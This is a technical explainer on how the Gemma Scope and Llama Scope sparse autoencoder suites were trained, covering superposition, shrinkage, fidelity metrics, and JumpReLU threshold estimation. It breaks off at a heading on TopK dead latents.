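# How the open sparse autoencoder suites Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were trained

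## What the suites contain and what a training recipe decides

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public suites of SAEs. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. A team from Fudan University and partner institutions released Llama Scope in October 2024 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind added Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025.

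Nobody knows in advance which directions are right, so an SAE can't be trained to match them. Instead, it is trained to reconstruct activations well while using only a few directions for each one. Many different sets of directions do reasonably well on this objective, and which one the SAE learns depends on the training recipe.

### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each token at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B that vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read. Anyone who has the model's weights can record all of these numbers, but interpreting them is harder.

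Interpreting single neurons, the individual units of a network, mostly fails because neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. A neuron in an older vision model responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

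One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained on synthetic data. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

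Superposition makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31, so a feature present at strength 1 also shows up at strength 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. The network can remove this interference by ignoring small values if features rarely occur together. If they often do, the interference adds up and superposition stops being useful, so it depends on features being rare.

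*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, from polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several features. Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but a network with only as many features as neurons could also have polysemantic neurons if it stored the features along directions that don't line up with the neurons. In that case, rotating the axes would be enough to recover the features. Under superposition no rotation works, because there are more features than axes, so recovering them requires a set of directions larger than the dimension of the space.

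The working hypothesis behind SAEs is therefore that an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is approximately a sparse linear combination:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction for one feature, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. It is plausible that these features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that will draw on relativity when the question is about Einstein but probably won't when it is writing about omelettes. Early results were encouraging. In *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

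The hypothesis may well be only partly true. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) claim in *Gemma Scope* only that a significant fraction of activations seem to have this form, and they list whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts as an open problem. They also ask about truly non-linear features, which no sum of fixed directions would capture.

### The network, and the flaw in its first loss function

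An SAE has one hidden layer. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, an encoder computes $M$ hidden values and a decoder turns them back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. Lieberum and colleagues call each hidden unit a latent and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model is thought to represent, since a latent may not match one. The width $M$ is much larger than $n$, by a factor of 8 or 32 in Llama Scope.

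The function $\sigma$ decides which latents are active. The first SAEs for language models used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, together with an L1 penalty on the latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1.$$

Since the latents are never negative, the L1 norm is their sum. The goal is to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, whereas the sum does. However, the network could halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling every decoder column. Trainers prevent this by keeping decoder columns at a fixed length, normally 1.

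There is a worse problem, called shrinkage. Take the simplest case, where the activation is a single feature of strength $a$ along a direction that the SAE has learned perfectly, so $\mathbf{x} = a\,\mathbf{d}$ with $\|\mathbf{d}\| = 1$. The loss for a latent value $f$ is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$ (or $f = 0$ if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$). The best possible answer under this loss is too small by $\lambda/2$, even though the SAE has found exactly the right direction. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.8 and a feature of strength 0.3 comes out as 0.1, so weak features lose proportionally more. With two active latents whose directions have cosine $c$, the same calculation gives a shortfall of $\lambda / (2(1+c))$ on each. A real encoder doesn't solve this minimisation exactly for every token, but this is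 the target that training pulls it towards.

Here $\lambda$ sets both the cut-off below which a latent stays off and the size of the error in every active latent, so raising it to remove spurious activations makes all the genuine ones less accurate. Google DeepMind's announcement describes the same problem, saying that the original architecture had difficulty detecting which features are present and estimating their strength at the same time. Gemma Scope replaced that architecture with JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, and Llama Scope replaced it with TopK, which keeps only the $K$ largest latents.

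*Llama Scope* (2024) gives the ReLU loss with the reconstruction error unsquared, which is probably a slip of notation. Taken literally, this loss would cause no shrinkage in the simple case above, because minimising $|a - f| + \lambda f$ gives $f = a$ exactly for any $\lambda$ below 1. Yet the paper describes shrinkage as a defect of this kind of SAE.

### L0, delta loss and variance unexplained

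L0, one of three measurements that recur in work on these suites, is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. A lower L0 leaves fewer latents to inspect per token but, all else equal, makes the reconstruction worse, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without its L0. Lieberum and colleagues therefore train several SAEs at each width with different values of $\lambda$ and plot fidelity against L0.

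Delta loss is the increase in a language model's cross-entropy loss on next-token prediction when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation at one place in the model. It is Gemma Scope's primary measure of reconstruction fidelity. The team computed it on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, excluding special tokens such as padding.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) ignores the rest of the model and looks only at reconstruction. It divides the SAE's squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$:

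$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2}.$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than a constant. FVU counts every error the same whether or not it affects later layers, so FVU and delta loss can lead to different conclusions about an SAE. In Gemma Scope, FVU is roughly comparable across the three places in a layer where the team trained SAEs, while delta loss is consistently higher for the residual stream.

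The Llama Scope team reports explained variance, which looks like it should be $1 - \text{FVU}$. It isn't, because their denominator is the squared length of the activation itself, with no mean subtracted:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{Llama}} = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}.$$

The gap between the two is easy to work out if one averages numerator and denominator over tokens. The mean squared length of an activation equals its variance plus $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2$. Write $m$ for the share of the squared length that sits in the mean, $m = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 / \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$. Then

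$$\text{EV}_{\text{Llama}} = 1 - (1 - m)\,\text{FVU}.$$

Suppose half the squared length is in the mean. An SAE with an FVU of 0.30 explains 70% of the variance on Gemma Scope's definition and 85% on Llama Scope's. A useless SAE that outputs the mean for every token gets 0% on the first and 50% on the second. So Llama Scope's formula always gives the higher number, and by an amount that depends on $m$. Since $m$ can differ from layer to layer, even two layers within Llama Scope aren't quite on the same footing. To convert the figures one would have to measure $m$ on the original activations. (Differences in language model and evaluation text would still remain.)

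Gemma Scope's training run produces something close to the Llama Scope quantity, though Lieberum and colleagues don't use it as their fidelity metric. They rescale activations so that their mean squared length is 1, which makes the raw reconstruction error during training a fraction of the uncentred squared length.

None of these numbers measures whether the latents mean anything to a person. Lieberum and colleagues write that there is no consensus on a reliable metric for SAE quality.

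### What the teams released, and why in the open

By mid-2024 the largest SAEs were Anthropic's, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's, trained on GPT-4. The Llama Scope team compares its own suite with both. The two language models are proprietary, so outside researchers couldn't run new text through the SAEs, intervene on a latent and watch the output change, or train a competing SAE on the same activations. Lieberum and colleagues note that work on open models mostly dealt with small models, or with the residual stream at a single layer of a larger one.

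Circuit analysis traces how latents in one layer cause latents in later layers to fire, so it needs SAEs throughout the same model. Llama Scope gives this as one reason for covering many positions, and adds that some questions need SAEs of several widths, such as how one broad latent splits into narrower ones as the width grows. Few academic groups could pay for all this, since Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

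| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made by | Google DeepMind | Fudan University and partners | Google DeepMind |
| Released | July–August 2024 | October 2024 | December 2025 |
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat versions |
| Positions in each layer | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | the same, plus a transcoder | the same, plus transcoders |
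| Widths on every layer | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | 32K and 128K | 16K and 256K |
| Largest width | 1M, at three layers of each model | 128K | 1M, at four layers of each model |
| Count | over 400 in the main release; over 2,000 with all sparsity levels | 256 | 12 SAEs per layer of each model version, plus transcoders and multi-layer models |
| Activation rule | JumpReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
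| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | Apache 2.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

Gemma Scope's count of "more than 400" SAEs covers 26 layers in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B model, with three positions per layer and two widths per position, which makes 408. The figure of over 2,000 counts the same SAEs at different sparsity levels, roughly five for each combination of layer, position and width. The team also advertises more than 30 million latents. Counting one SAE per combination gives about 25 million. The six SAEs with a million latents each bring the total to just over 31 million, and other extras add a little more. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of these latents probably overlap, which one would expect when neighbouring layers share a residual stream.

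Gemma Scope also includes SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 27B and three layers of the chat version of the 9B model, plus one set of transcoders for the 2B model. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, while an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input.

Llama Scope's 256 sparse autoencoders cover 32 layers, with four positions per layer and two widths per position. One of the four positions is the transcoder, so strictly the suite has 192 autoencoders and 64 transcoders. Together they have about 21 million latents. The count of 256 implies one sparsity level for each combination of layer, position and width, whereas Gemma Scope offers a choice. The licence is on OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

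Gemma Scope 2 is the largest of the three suites, with over a trillion trained parameters according to Google DeepMind's announcement of 19 December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, technical paper dated 16 September 2025) trained SAEs for each layer at three positions, two widths and two sparsity targets, which gives the 12 in the table, and did the same for the chat version of every model. They also added networks that span several layers, because the original suite treated each layer separately and a single feature may be spread over several. They write that they are now more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and real-world uses such as debugging strange model behaviour, and less excited than before about fundamental research into new SAE architectures.

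### The decisions in a recipe

Anyone who trains a suite like this has to settle roughly the following, and the choices interact.

- The activation rule. This fixes how the SAE decides that a latent is on, and whether shrinkage comes with it.
- How many latents fire on each token, and how often any one latent may fire. Teams control this through $\lambda$, through $K$, or by naming a target L0 directly.
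- The width. More latents reconstruct better at the same L0, but the extra ones may be finer slices of concepts that a narrower SAE already had.
- Which activations to train on: the position inside a layer, the layers themselves, and whether the text goes through a base model or its chat version.
- How many tokens to train on, and whether to store their activations on disk or recompute them for each run. This sounds like housekeeping, but it limits how many alternatives a team can afford to try on everything above.

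A researcher who downloads a finished suite inherits most of its training choices. She can pick a width and a sparsity level in Gemma Scope, but only a width in Llama Scope. She has to accept the activation rule, the positions and the training text unless she has the budget to train new autoencoders.

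## The JumpReLU rule in Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope's activation rule, JumpReLU, gives every latent its own learned threshold. A latent keeps its value if that value exceeds the threshold and otherwise becomes zero. The function was already known by 2024, and its name comes from a 2019 paper on defending networks against adversarial inputs. SAEs lacked a good way to learn the thresholds until *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced one, which Gemma Scope follows closely. The two teams overlap heavily, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan led the SAE training for both.

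### The forward pass and the loss

During training the encoder first subtracts the decoder's bias from the activation, then computes one number per latent, the pre-activation $\pi_i$:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}.$$

JumpReLU then compares each pre-activation with that latent's threshold $\theta_i > 0$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \pi_i(\mathbf{x})\, H(\pi_i(\mathbf{x}) - \theta_i),$$

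where $H$ is the Heaviside step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The decoder is the same as in any other SAE.

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 1.0 when its feature is present and varies between −0.2 and 0.2 when it is absent. A ReLU lets the positive half of that noise through, so the latent is active on many tokens where the feature is absent. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.2 removes these false positives but also reduces the 1.0 to 0.8, whereas a JumpReLU threshold of 0.2 removes them and leaves the 1.0 unchanged.

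The loss is the squared error plus a charge of $\lambda$ for every active latent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0, \qquad \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 = \sum_i H(\pi_i(\mathbf{x}) - \theta_i).$$

This loss penalizes an active latent equally whether its value is 0.1 or 10, so it doesn't push latents toward smaller values. Halving the latents and doubling the decoder columns doesn't lower the loss either. Gemma Scope keeps the decoder columns at unit length, though Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that removing this constraint didn't change the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. They hadn't fully explored the consequences of removing it.

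The jump alone doesn't account for the improvement. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post that announced the method, the developers said from memory, without giving figures, that keeping the jump but going back to an L1 penalty gave a worse trade-off.

### Why the thresholds get no gradient

Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 0.5 on one token and a threshold of 0.3. Raising the threshold to 0.301 leaves the latent's value at 0.5, so the loss stays the same. As a function of the threshold, the loss on this token is flat everywhere except for a jump at 0.5. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent never moves the threshold.

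The encoder and decoder weights get a gradient only from the reconstruction error, because the sparsity penalty is a count, which changes in whole steps and so gives them no gradient. This means $\lambda$ has no direct effect on the weights, which learn to reconstruct the input with whichever latents are on. The penalty can make the SAE sparse only by changing the thresholds, so if they don't train, the SAE doesn't become sparse.

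Training, however, minimises the average loss over many tokens, which is not flat in $\theta_i$. If $\theta_i$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, latent $i$ turns off on the tokens whose pre-activation lay between $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i + \delta$. These are a fraction $p_i(\theta_i)\,\delta$ of all tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability density of the pre-activation.

On each of those tokens the penalty falls by $\lambda$, and the reconstruction error changes too. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the part of the activation that the decoder bias and all the other latents leave unexplained. With latent $i$ on at strength $\theta_i$, the squared error is $\|\mathbf{e} - \theta_i \mathbf{d}_i\|^2$. With it off, the error is $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$. For a decoder direction of length 1, turning the latent off therefore adds

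$$\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{e} - \theta_i\mathbf{d}_i\|^2 = 2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\!\cdot\mathbf{e} - \theta_i^2.$$

Putting the pieces together gives the slope of the average loss:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\!\cdot\mathbf{e} - \theta_i^2 \;\big|\; \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

The bracket is the amount by which a borderline activation reduces reconstruction error, minus the penalty $\lambda$ for letting it through. If the reduction is larger than $\lambda$, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold to let more such activations in. If it is smaller, gradient descent raises the threshold.

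### Where a threshold settles

The simplest case is a latent that doesn't overlap with any other active latent and whose pre-activation equals the strength of its direction in the activation. At the threshold, $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}$ is then just $\theta_i$, and the error saved by keeping the latent on is $2\theta_i^2 - \theta_i^2 = \theta_i^2$. The slope is zero when

$$\theta_i = \sqrt{\lambda}.$$

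Gemma Scope's values of $\lambda$ include $6 \times 10^{-4}$ ($\sqrt{\lambda} \approx 0.024$), which gives an L0 of about 50 for SAEs on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

The threshold is in normalised units, in which the activation vector has a mean squared length of 1. If 50 latents of equal strength and at right angles to each other made up an activation vector of length 1, each would have a value of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. The threshold is about a sixth of that. A latent right at the threshold accounts for 0.06% of the mean squared length, which is exactly the sparsity penalty for one active latent.

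An L1 penalty set to give the same cut-off would shrink every active latent by 0.024, so a latent with a true value of 0.1 would lose about a quarter of it. JumpReLU keeps that latent at 0.1.

In classical sparse coding, an algorithm searches for the few coefficients that best explain a signal. Combining squared error with an L0 penalty there leads to the same kind of square-root cut-off as in SAEs. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) describes an algorithm for this problem, iterative hard thresholding, which zeroes any coefficient below the cut-off and leaves the larger ones unchanged.

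Real latents do overlap, and this is where $\sqrt{\lambda}$ stops being reliable. Suppose the encoder measures a latent by projecting the activation onto its decoder direction, as it does at the start of training, when Gemma Scope sets $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ to the transpose of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$. Suppose also that another latent is active at strength 0.1 and that the two directions have a cosine of 0.1. The other latent then adds 0.01 to the first one's pre-activation, although its own term in the reconstruction already covers that part of the activation. If the pre-activation is too high by an amount $s$ in this way, the error saved at the threshold is only $\theta^2 - 2\theta s$, and the balance point becomes

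$$\theta = s + \sqrt{s^2 + \lambda}.$$

The threshold rises from 0.024 to 0.036 with $s = 0.01$ and falls to 0.016 with $s = -0.01$, where the amount the other latents leave to explain is larger than the pre-activation. The actual threshold depends on an average over all borderline tokens, each with a different set of other active latents. The encoder can also learn to subtract some of the interference, since its weights can diverge from the decoder's after initialisation.

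There is some evidence that these complications matter a lot. If $\sqrt{\lambda}$ alone set the thresholds, SAEs with a smaller $\lambda$ would have a higher L0 and lower thresholds. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) measured the opposite in JumpReLU SAEs, where thresholds rose with L0. Encoder biases rose too, and the paper suggests that the thresholds may partly be offsetting them. These SAEs were trained with a later variant of the method that uses a different penalty, so the result may not carry over to Gemma Scope. I'd still treat $\sqrt{\lambda}$ as an order-of-magnitude guide, not a prediction for any particular latent.

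### Estimating the slope from a batch

The formula for the slope requires an average over tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and in a finite batch there won't be any. Kernel density estimation gets around this by using tokens that are close. It gives each token a weight according to its distance from the threshold, through a function $K$ (the kernel) and a width $\varepsilon$ (the bandwidth). With $N$ tokens in the batch, numbered by $t$, the estimate of the slope is

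$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{I_{i,t} - \lambda}{\varepsilon}\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_{i,t} - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{i,t}$ is the latent's pre-activation on token $t$, and $I_{i,t}$ is $2\theta_i$ times the component of the SAE's reconstruction error along $\mathbf{d}_i$ on that token.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rectangular kernel, equal to 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. A token therefore counts only if its pre-activation is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold.

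To get this estimate out of ordinary training software, they use a straight-through estimator. This is an old trick for functions with useless derivatives: compute the real function on the forward pass, but use a made-up derivative on the backward pass. Here the made-up derivative follows from the shape of the jump. When the threshold passes a pre-activation $z$, the output drops from $z$ to 0, so the true derivative is an infinitely narrow spike of size $-\theta$ located at $z = \theta$. The step function in the penalty has a similar spike of size $-1$. Replacing each spike with a bump of width $\varepsilon$ gives

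$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) \;\to\; -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}H(z-\theta) \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The derivative of the squared error with respect to $f_i$ is $-2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$. Multiplying it by the first bump gives $I_i K/\varepsilon$, and multiplying $\lambda$ by the second gives $-\lambda K/\varepsilon$. Their sum, averaged over the batch, is the kernel estimate above. The average therefore estimates the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the threshold, even though the derivative on any single token is fictitious.

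$I_i$ differs slightly from the saving derived earlier because it uses the full residual $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which already has latent $i$ subtracted when that latent is on. For tokens just below the threshold it equals $2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}$, and for tokens just above it is about $2\theta_i^2$ less. If there are equally many tokens on each side, the average is $2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e} - \theta_i^2$, which matches the earlier saving. For the isolated latent, a token just above the threshold always pushes the threshold up with force $\lambda$. A token just below pushes it down with force $2\theta^2 - \lambda$ once $\theta^2$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. The two forces balance at $\theta^2 = \lambda$.

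These substitute derivatives apply only to the thresholds. In principle, the same method could also give the encoder weights a gradient from the sparsity penalty, but the developers wrote in the discussion of their post that this had worked less well than using it for the thresholds alone.

### Choosing the bandwidth

A wide window includes tokens that aren't really borderline. Take the isolated latent again and assume that its pre-activations are spread evenly around the threshold. The tokens in the lower half of the window have an average pre-activation of $\theta - \varepsilon/4$, not $\theta$, so the estimate makes borderline activations look less valuable than they are. The estimated slope is zero when $\theta^2 - \theta\varepsilon/4 = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 6\times 10^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the threshold ends up 0.5% too high, which hardly matters. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$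 it ends up 11% too high. (If pre-activations crowd together just below the threshold, the error shrinks and can reverse.)

A narrow window, by contrast, catches too few tokens. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens, or about 12 times in a batch of 4,096. Suppose its active values are spread evenly over a range of 0.1 above the threshold, with the same density just below it. A window of 0.001 then catches one token every eight batches on average. With 131,072 latents at the same L0, it catches one every 64 batches. Cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of ten makes these events ten times rarer, and the factor $1/\varepsilon$ gives each one ten times the weight.

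Lieberum and colleagues found that a large $\varepsilon$ gave SAEs with good sparsity but worse fidelity than they could have had, as one would expect if the thresholds ended up too high. With a small $\varepsilon$, the gradient estimates were so noisy that the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs didn't become sparse. They tried a range of values at multiple layers and sites, found that 0.001 was a good compromise, and used it for every SAE in the suite. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that the statistical literature on bandwidth selection has more principled ways to set $\varepsilon$.

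It's somewhat surprising that a bandwidth of 0.001 is wide enough. In the discussion of the post, the developers acknowledged that at this setting hardly any activations fall inside the window, even for the latents that fire most often. Rajamanoharan had worried about this beforehand. He argued that training still works because each step changes a threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out over many steps, and because the penalty mostly matters for latents that fire often. The team tried larger batches and momentum, which should both reduce the noise, but neither helped much. Rajamanoharan also suspected that a single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, but giving each latent its own bandwidth would require a reliable way to adapt it during training.

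The shape of the kernel does not seem to matter. Triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabolic) kernels all gave similar curves of fidelity against sparsity for SAEs trained on 2 billion tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. So few tokens fall in the window that weighting them more smoothly makes little difference.

### Input scaling, starting values and warm-up

Suitable values of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on the scale of the activations, and raw activation norms in Gemma 2 vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If activations are ten times larger, the squared error is a hundred times larger, so the same $\lambda$ is a hundred times weaker relative to it. The thresholds and the bandwidth $\varepsilon$ also need to be ten times larger.

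Lieberum and colleagues divide all the activations from a site by one constant $C$, chosen so that their mean squared norm becomes 1. Because $C$ is the same for every token, unusually long activation vectors remain so after scaling. The scaling lets them use one value of $\varepsilon$ for the whole suite and comparable values of $\lambda$ across layers. At a site with $C = 200$, getting the same SAE without scaling would require $\lambda = 24$ instead of $6\times10^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ instead of $0.001$.

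Later work also needed to scale activations. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that SAE training was very sensitive to its settings because the scale of activations differed so much between models, layers and sites. Dividing activations by a global standard deviation made training stable for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, two other language models and two image generators.

Every threshold starts at 0.001, about 24 times lower than the $\sqrt{\lambda}$ in the example. Decoder directions are initially random, and in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically gives a pre-activation of 0.016 for an activation of length 1. A little under half of the latents then exceed the threshold, so an SAE with 16,384 latents starts with an L0 of roughly 7,800. The low starting value puts the thresholds where pre-activations are common. By the same rough arithmetic, on the order of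 a hundred tokens per batch fall in each latent's window at the start, compared with one every several batches later on.

At that L0, a $\lambda$ of $6\times10^{-4}$ would give a penalty of about 4.7, several times the mean squared length of the activations. The penalty would dominate the loss before the SAE had learned to reconstruct anything. This is probably why Gemma Scope raises $\lambda$ linearly from 0 to its final value over the first 10,000 steps, though the paper doesn't give a reason. Those steps cover about 41 million tokens, or 1% of the shortest training runs in the suite.

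The pseudocode in *Jumping Ahead* trains the logarithm of the threshold, so the threshold can't become negative. It also clips negative pre-activations to zero before applying JumpReLU. This keeps them from distorting the gradient when the threshold is below $\varepsilon/2$ and the window around it extends below zero.

Once training is over, the scaling is a nuisance to users, who would have to look up $C$ for every SAE. The team removes it by folding it into the parameters. JumpReLU makes this easy, because multiplying a pre-activation and its threshold by the same positive number multiplies the output by that number too. The released parameters are

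$$\mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = C\,\big(\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\big), \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\theta}' = C\,\boldsymbol{\theta},$$

with both weight matrices unchanged. The first equation also absorbs the subtraction of the decoder bias. The resulting SAE takes raw activations and returns raw reconstructions, with the same latents active on each token as before.

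The released thresholds and latent values are therefore in the units of the raw activations. With $C = 200$, a threshold of 0.024 in training becomes 4.9 in the released file. Since $C$ differs between layers and sites, latent values of 10 in two different SAEs may not be equally strong. Comparing a released threshold with $\sqrt{\lambda}$ requires dividing the threshold by $C$ first.

### How well the recipe travels

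Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their default settings transferred quite reliably to other models, sites and layers as long as they normalised the inputs. However, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by a researcher who works on SAEs, describes the original recipe as very difficult to train. In the researcher's experience, training takes around 2 billion tokens, and for the first billion or so L0 hardly drops and raising the sparsity coefficient seems to have no effect. The researcher also never got the recipe to work in a toy model. This is one practitioner's account, but one would expect thresholds to move slowly when the window catches so few tokens. Gemma Scope's SAEs were each trained on at least 4 billion tokens, so slow early progress wouldn't have stopped them from converging.

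The post recommends a variant from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Anthropic lets the substitute gradient reach all the parameters, which the Google DeepMind team had found less effective. It also replaces the L0 count with a smooth penalty based on the tanh function and adds a small extra loss to keep latents from dying. The bandwidth is 2, with inputs scaled to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$. For a vector of 4,096 entries and decoder columns of length 1, this is about 0.03 in Gemma Scope's units, or 30 times Gemma Scope's bandwidth. The post reports that this version trained easily and worked in toy models. Anthropic changed several things at once and says that it hasn't extensively tested them separately, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the wider bandwidth.

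Good defaults also depend on the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses an initial threshold of 1.0 and a bandwidth of 1.0 because those values perform better in its setting. A new project that reuses 0.001 should also reuse the input scaling, and probably redo the sweep.

### Why the team chose JumpReLU

Lieberum and colleagues give two reasons for choosing JumpReLU. One is that it had been shown to be a slight Pareto improvement over the alternatives, meaning somewhat better reconstruction at the same sparsity. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with TopK and with Gated SAEs, an earlier design from the same group that determines whether a latent is on separately from how strong it is. They call the result a "mild improvement" and note that it comes from a single model, Gemma 2 9B, although preliminary experiments on the Pythia models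 looked very similar. This limitation matters less for Gemma Scope, because Gemma 2 9B is one of the two models the suite covers in full.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a suite for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, also uses JumpReLU and cites Gemma Scope's "slight Pareto improvement" as a reason. This makes JumpReLU more common but does not test it independently.

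The other reason is that JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it. A token in the middle of a complicated argument may well involve more features than the first word of a document. With a separate threshold for each latent, the SAE can use, for example, 20 latents on one token and 120 on another, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each active latent.

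Researchers can't choose the L0 in advance. They have to pick a $\lambda$, train the SAE and then measure how many latents it uses, which is part of why Gemma Scope has several SAEs for every combination of site and width. *Jumping Ahead* already included a fix, which penalizes the distance between L0 and a target and uses the same substitute gradients. McDougall and colleagues adopted this kind of penalty for Gemma Scope 2 and lengthened the warm-up of $\lambda$ to 50,000 steps. They kept the thresholds' starting value, the input scaling and the bandwidth of 0.001.

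## The TopK rule in Llama Scope and how the two rules compare

TopK, the rule behind Llama Scope, sets L0 directly, whereas JumpReLU training controls it through $\lambda$ or a penalty for missing a target L0. On each token, a TopK SAE keeps its K largest latents and zeroes the rest, so with K = 50 every token has 50 active latents. TopK autoencoders date from 2013. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied them to language models and trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

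### TopK and its dead latents

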